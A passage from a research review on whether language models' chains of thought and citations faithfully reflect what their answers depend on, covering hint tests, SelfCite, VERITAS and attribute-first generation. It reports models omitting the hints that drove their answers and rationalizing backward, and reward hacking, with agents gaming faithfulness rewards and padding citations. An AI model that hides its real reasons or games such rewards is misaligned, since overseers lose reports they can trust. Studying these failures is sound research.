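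Lanham and colleagues found no benefit from dots. This is compatible with the New York results, because the model Lanham and colleagues studied had not been trained to use dots. Barez and colleagues note that the New York experiments worked particularly well with detailed supervision during training. So models can learn to use meaningless text, but this doesn't show that ordinary reasoning chains work that way.

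If a chain of thought helps only through its length, it causes the answer without being the reason for it, much like the passage in the painkiller case. If it helps because a name in it triggers a memory, it is more like the Kevlar example. Deleting the chain can't distinguish either case from proper use, because it removes the content, length and triggers together. The television example is better evidence that content mattered, because changing a number barely changes the chain's length. Lanham and colleagues also found that paraphrased chains gave about the same accuracy as the originals, so the benefit probably didn't depend on information hidden in the exact wording.

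### Incomplete or unfaithful

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. On their account, a chain is a faithful explanation only if it meets four conditions:

- each step matters to the conclusion, so that replacing it with its opposite would make a difference;
- the conclusion depends on the stated reasoning and not on some ulterior reason;
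- the chain discloses all the critical causes;
- the reasoning is sound.

The last condition, soundness, fits poorly with the others. People base beliefs on bad reasons, and a chain of thought that accurately reports a bad inference explains the answer well. Barez and colleagues say that soundness is not strictly required, since a model can reason badly, but they also call the four conditions jointly necessary.

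This position paper relies mostly on other people's experiments, but it adds a survey of 1,000 papers on chain of thought, which GPT-4o classified. In 21.7 percent of them, a central claim depended on the chain being faithful, as it did in 14 of the 35 medical papers. Together with the hint tests, this is a good argument against relying on unchecked chains. It doesn't show that most chains are unfaithful, and some may well be good explanations.

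Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint tests count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A chain of thought will leave things out because it has to compress a computation spread across the whole network into a few sentences. They ran hint tests on three small models, and at least 80 percent of the chains failed in every setting. They then ran other tests on the failed chains.

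In one test, researchers replaced the model's written chain of reasoning with three dots. This changed the answer in more than 20 percent of cases in many settings, and in up to 60 percent for one model, so those chains had contributed to the answer. In another test, researchers trained the model to forget the content of a single step, then asked the question again without a chain. For Llama-3.2-3B, forgetting at least one step changed the answer for half or more of the chains they could test. This suggests that the model used the same information that the chain stated, but not that it used the written chain, because the question was asked without one.

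Zaman and Srivastava also drew up to 128 chains of thought for each question to see whether any mentioned the hint. When the hint came from a professor, the chance that at least one of 16 chains mentioned it was close to 90 percent for Gemma-3-4B and below 50 percent for the other two models. When the hint was in metadata or marked with black squares, the chance barely rose with more chains. Zaman and Srivastava interpret the increase they found with more chains as a sign that single chains are incomplete rather than unfaithful.

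This argument is weak. If every question were alike and each chain had a 13.4 percent chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 chains mentions it would be 1 − 0.866¹⁶, or 90 percent. A reader who sees one chain would still find no mention of the hint 87 percent of the time. The flat results for the other hints add little support, because a chance of 0.1 percent per chain gives only 1.6 percent for 16. Different rates of mention could therefore produce both patterns, whatever the reason chains leave out the hint.

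Their mediation experiment is more convincing. They combined prompts and chains from different runs to separate the hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the chain, counting only chains that didn't mention the hint. For example, suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 0.10 with no hint and the original chain. Adding the hint but keeping that chain raises the probability to 0.30, a direct effect of 0.20. Removing the hint but using the chain that the model wrote with it gives 0.60, an indirect effect of 0.50. With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three models on all three sets of questions, so those chains had helped produce the answers even though they didn't mention the professor.

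The result depends on the hint and the model. When metadata listed the answer, the direct effect was usually larger. For the larger Qwen-3-32B, that hint had a negative indirect effect. The model's chains of thought made the hinted answer less likely on average, so they can't explain why it followed the hint.

Some of the evidence against chains of thought comes from experiments that don't use hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a study by Arcuschin and colleagues in which models sometimes answered "yes" both to whether X is greater than Y and to whether Y is greater than X, and gave reasoning each time. The 2026 paper also distinguishes chains that give a false cause for a decision from chains that only omit part of what went into it. Zaman and Srivastava's objection works as a defense only for chains with omissions.

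In their 2026 revision, Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but they consider any notable amount of it dangerous. They also say that a chain need not report every internal computation. The remaining disagreement is mostly about what to conclude from an omission. An auditor has good reason to object when a chain omits a hint that changed the answer, because it is hard to think of a more important cause. But the omission doesn't show that the reasons given in the chain had no effect on the answer.

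### Whether the stated reasons were the basis

Suppose a professor tells a student that the answer is C, and she looks for an argument for it and finds one that convinces her. When asked for her reasons, she gives the argument and doesn't mention the professor. Her account is incomplete, but the argument may still be one of her reasons. To find out, we can apply McCain's third condition and ask whether she would still believe the answer if she had the argument but not the professor's opinion.

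Zaman and Srivastava come close to this test when they run the model with the altered chain and no hint. If the model still gives the hinted answer, the chain is enough to produce it without the hint. An ordinary hint test can't show this, because rerunning the model without the hint also changes the chain. However, Zaman and Srivastava report average probabilities, so we don't know how many individual answers would have stayed the same.

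Even when an answer depends on the written chain of reasoning, the model may have chosen that reasoning because of the hint. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backward from the user's suggested answer to a cosine of 0.8. An evaluation therefore has to test both how the chain affects the answer and where the chain came from.

For an answer with a citation, we could test both links by editing the passage and the chain separately. Suppose the tenant's model writes, "The passage requires 60 days' notice, so the answer is 60 days." We first change the passage to 45 days but keep the chain up to "60 days' notice". If the model still answers "60 days", the answer probably comes from the chain or the model's memory, and changing the number in the chain as well would help to tell which. We then let the model write a new chain from the edited passage. If the model writes in the new chain that the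 passage requires 45 days but still answers "60 days", it has read the passage correctly but not based its answer on it.

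## Training and designing models to use what they cite

A model can read a passage correctly and still base its answer on something else. Tests detect this only after the model has answered, and most readers can't run them. It would be better to make sure beforehand that the answer is based on the cited evidence, either by training the model to use that evidence or by limiting what it can see when it writes.

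### Turning a deletion test into a reward

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, use deletion to teach a model which sentences to cite. Suppose the model writes a statement r from a context C and cites a set of sentences E. The reward for that citation has two parts:

drop = log p(r | C) − log p(r | C without E)

hold = log p(r | only E) − log p(r | C)

The drop is large if the model would be unlikely to write the statement without the cited sentences. The hold is near zero or positive if those sentences are enough alone. When we add the two, log p(r | C) cancels:

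reward = log p(r | only E) − log p(r | C without E)

Suppose the context consists of the memo about room 14 and a lunch menu. The model gives "room 14" a probability of 0.95 with the memo and 0.05 without it.

| Cited text | Drop | Hold | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memo | 2.94 | 0 | 2.94 |
| Lunch menu | 0 | −2.94 | −2.94 |
| Both | 2.94 | 0 | 2.94 |

The reward is clearly higher for citing the memo than for citing the menu, but it doesn't penalize citing both. Citing the whole context would score as high as citing only the right sentence. Chuang and colleagues therefore exclude citations longer than 384 tokens, unless the citation is a single sentence.

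In the simplest version of the method, the model writes its response, then samples ten citations for each statement and keeps the one with the highest reward. In one example, a statement about privacy law drew on sentences 302, 303 and 306 of a government report. The model first cited 303, 305 and 306, which earned a reward of 0.547. One of the samples cited the correct three sentences and earned 0.578. To avoid sampling for every answer, the researchers also trained the model to prefer the improved citations to the original ones, using 2,000 pairs of documents and questions.

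Chuang and colleagues started with an 8-billion-parameter model that another team had already trained to cite. On a benchmark of five long-document tasks, its citations had an average F1 score of 73.8. Sampling raised this to 77.5, training to 77.9, and both together to 79.1. They say that citations should point to the sources a model actually used, but GPT-4o graded these citations by whether the cited sentences supported the statements. The results therefore show that the citations became more correct, but not how many became faithful.

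### When the model knows the answer

SelfCite's reward is much less informative when the model could answer from memory. In the Berlin example, the drop for the first document is only 0.01. The hold doesn't help much either, because the model also answers "Berlin" when it has only the document about nightlife. Citing the right document earns 0.01 and citing the wrong one earns −0.01, a gap of 0.02, compared with 5.89 in the memo and menu example. A small disturbance from the deletion could therefore make the wrong citation score higher. Trinh and colleagues found that removal-based rankings change a lot once a model has learned the material.

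If the model recalled "Berlin" without using either document, no citation would be faithful. But citing nothing scores −0.01, so the method would still choose the first document.

SelfCite chooses better citations for a statement without changing the statement itself. Sampling changes only the citation markers, and the preferred and rejected responses in each training pair contain the same statements. Training barely changed the correctness of the answers, from 69.6 to 69.8. SelfCite can make citations reflect more accurately what an answer depends on, but it doesn't directly reward the model for depending more on the documents.

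*UltraBERT-JEV* (2026) uses the same reward to label evidence for training a smaller model, but scores the correct answer instead of the labeling model's own. The paper notes that the reward is then informative only where the labeling model gives that answer a high probability. Such labels should work best for questions that the labeling model gets right with the evidence and wrong without it.

### Rewarding reasoning that matches the documents

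VERITAS rewards what a search agent writes after it has read its search results. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, built it on Search-R1, one of the agents that Khan and Bhuyan later tested. They distinguish three kinds of faithfulness:

- the agent's search follows from the thought before it;
- its next thought properly uses the retrieved information;
- its final answer follows from its last thought.

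Search-R1 already did well on the first, so the training added rewards only for the other two. A 14-billion-parameter language model, trained on 24,000 examples labeled by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged whether each thought used the retrieved text. A program checked whether the words of the final answer appeared in the last thought. These rewards had weights of 0.05 and 0.02, compared with 1 for a correct answer.

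The version with only the first of these rewards did best. Averaged over seven sets of questions, the share of thoughts that properly used the retrieved text, a measure of faithfulness, rose from 60.8 to 69.7 percent, and the share of correct answers rose from 43.1 to 44.7 percent.

The first gain may overstate the improvement, because the researchers used the same judge model for training and evaluation. The judge agreed with a human on 91 of 100 examples, but those came from before the new training, which could reward the agent for exploiting the judge's mistakes.

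The judge also compares two texts, as a reader does when checking a citation. Suppose the agent recalls a birthplace, finds the same one in a search result and writes, "The article says she was born in New Kensington." The judge would accept this thought whether the answer came from the article or from memory. We could test whether training made the agent use its documents more by changing the birthplace in the search results and comparing how often the agent gives the new birthplace before and after training.

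### A penalty for following planted words

Khan and Bhuyan found that rewarding correct answers didn't make citations noticeably more faithful, so they propose adding their planting test to training. The agent would lose reward whenever its citation moved to the passage with the planted words. A program could do all the checking, without a judge model. Nobody appears to have tried this yet.

The penalty alone would not be enough, because an agent that always cites passage 1 would never follow words planted in another passage. It would avoid every penalty, but its citations would be worthless. Adding a reward for citing passages that support the answer would fix this, but an agent could still earn the reward and avoid the penalty by answering from memory and then carefully looking for a supporting passage.

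An agent might also learn to recognize the planted text, for instance by noticing that a passage ends in a sentence fragment, and avoid citing it, so training would need to vary its position and wording. The planted text also should not support the answer, or training would penalize correct citations.

### Choosing the evidence before writing

Another approach is to choose the evidence first and write only from that. Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, divide the work into three steps:

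1. Select short spans of text from the documents.
2. Group the spans that belong in the same sentence and put the groups in order.
3. Write each sentence from its group of spans and the sentences already written.

The spans for each sentence then serve as its citation. Slobodkin and colleagues compared this method with a model that cited whole documents as it wrote. Human raters checked whether each sentence's citations fully supported it.

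| | Sentences fully supported | Time to check a text |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions, spans chosen first | 94.4% | 35 seconds |
| Answers to questions, whole documents cited | 87.6% | 59 seconds |
| Summaries, spans chosen first | 79.9% | 22 seconds |
| Summaries, whole documents cited | 89.3% | 47 seconds |

How much such a design guarantees depends on the text the model is given in the last step. In the version that people rated, the model still gets the documents, with the chosen spans marked, and is instructed to use only those spans, but it doesn't always do so. In one summary, the marked span mentioned only "the president's campaign finance report", but the model's sentence named Obama. Slobodkin and colleagues report that in such cases the details missing from the marked spans were in nearby sentences. The name may have come from there or from the model's training.

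They also fine-tuned a smaller model that receives only the chosen spans, the sentences already written and the question, if there is one. The text outside the spans can't directly affect a new sentence, though it may have affected which spans were chosen. An entailment model judged that the spans supported only 52.7 percent of the sentences in answers to questions, or 56.0 percent when it could read the full sentences around the spans. Some of these judgments are probably wrong, but when a sentence did contain a fact missing from the spans, the fine-tuned model can't have read it in the hidden text, so it must often have recalled or invented it.

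Even when the last step receives only "The capital of Germany is Berlin", the model can still answer from its weights. The design therefore meets only half of the sufficiency requirement drawn from McCain's theory, because it removes the other passages but doesn't block recall.

Quotation gives a stronger guarantee. When the fine-tuned model selects spans, a program blocks any sequence of words that isn't in the documents. If a final answer had to be quoted this way, a model couldn't write "New Kensington" when the documents said only "Pittsburgh", though its memory could still influence which words it chose from them.

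That influence can defeat the purpose of selecting first. A model might recall "Berlin", select a span that contains it and then copy the answer from there. The copied answer would depend on the span, but the span would be a post-rationalization. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) describes an extreme case from text classification. If the selector and classifier are trained together, the selector could pick out a period in every positive text and a comma in every negative one. The classifier's verdict would then depend entirely on the selected punctuation, even though the punctuation isn't evidence for that verdict.

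Later systems address parts of this problem. *SPIRE* (2026) instructs the model that selects evidence not to cite a passage just because it "triggers knowledge you already have", which is what happens in the Kevlar case. But a model may not be able to tell when a passage has only triggered what it already knew. *EviGen* (2026), a system for clinical predictions, ranks passages by how much they contributed to the prediction, then has a language model quote and reason over the top ones. The ranking gives some evidence of what the prediction depended on, but the language model could still add its own medical knowledge to the explanation.

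### Training on the test

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people optimize for it. Hsia and colleagues showed that the kind of test SelfCite uses as a reward can fail badly in this way. They studied classifiers that highlight the words behind a verdict, and scored the highlights by removing those words and by keeping only them. They then added a component that detected which kind of text it had received. It passed complete texts to the original classifier, but gave a confidence of 0 in the original verdict when the highlighted words were missing and 1 when only those words were present.

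On movie reviews, the added component raised one method's removal score from 0.18 to 0.89, although the method's verdicts and highlights for complete reviews stayed the same. With the component, even randomly chosen highlights scored better than every ordinary method on the two scores combined.

Hsia and colleagues built this trick by hand, so their work doesn't show that a model would learn it in training. A single round of SelfCite training gives a model little opportunity to learn it, because SelfCite scores the citations before the model changes. The risk would be greater if a model kept scoring itself as it learned. It could then raise its reward by becoming less confident whenever the cited text was missing, without improving its citations.

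SelfCite did produce a simpler shortcut: the model could learn to cite more text rather than better text, because the highest-scoring citations tended to be slightly longer than the originals. Chuang and colleagues countered this by adding random nearby sentences to the shorter citations in the training pairs. F1 on one set of questions was 64.1 before training and rose to 71.5 with this correction. Without it, F1 fell to 60.5 and the average citation grew to 152.9 tokens. When they used 8,000 training examples instead of 2,000, citations still grew to 195.2 tokens and F1 dropped back to 64.4.

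Rewards for reasoning have had similar problems. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) rewarded each sentence that was faithful to the context, and the model began to write correct sentences that added no information, so the method needed a further penalty. In VERITAS, applying the rewards from the start of training raised the share of thoughts that used the retrieved text to 76.6 percent. However, 43.3 percent of answers were correct, compared with 44.7 percent when the rewards were introduced later. Xu, Wu and colleagues say the agent had learned to "hack the faithfulness reward". They may be right, but an agent that really relied on its documents would also lose some correct answers when the search results were poor.

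A loophole in a reward doesn't always matter in practice. Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *HERALD*, found that a reward for search agents sometimes scored an answer just as highly when it cited a passage the agent had never retrieved, but agents cited such passages in only 18 of 58,368 training runs.

Citation scores can also improve for reasons unrelated to evidence. *Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence* (2026) trained a model only to judge whether a document supports a statement, contradicts it or doesn't mention it. The model's citations then matched human choices better, scoring 0.564 instead of 0.493. The model cites nothing when it judges that the document doesn't mention the statement, so better verdicts were enough to improve the citation score.

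The most direct evidence on whether such gains are real comes from training models on one test and measuring them on the others. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for written reasoning in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, using three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. For each question, they sampled several chains of thought and scored them on one test, such as whether inserting a mistake changed the answer. They then trained the model on the highest-scoring chains, and in some runs also trained it to avoid the lowest-scoring ones.

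Four of the tests cut, reworded, corrupted or replaced the reasoning chain. Training on one of these improved the score on another in 45 of 72 comparisons on science questions and 51 of 72 on logic questions. If the tests had nothing in common, we would expect about 36 improvements in each set. Training on a fifth test, which makes the model forget the content of a reasoning step, improved scores on other tests more consistently, in 47 of 55 comparisons. The tests therefore seem to have something in common, but a higher score on the test used in training is weak evidence that a model has become more faithful in general.

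Improvement on a test that wasn't used in training is much better evidence than improvement on the one that was, especially if the two tests have different weaknesses. For a model trained with SelfCite's reward or the planting penalty, a good test would be to change a date in the cited passage and see whether the answer changes to match. The published results for SelfCite and VERITAS don't include such a test.
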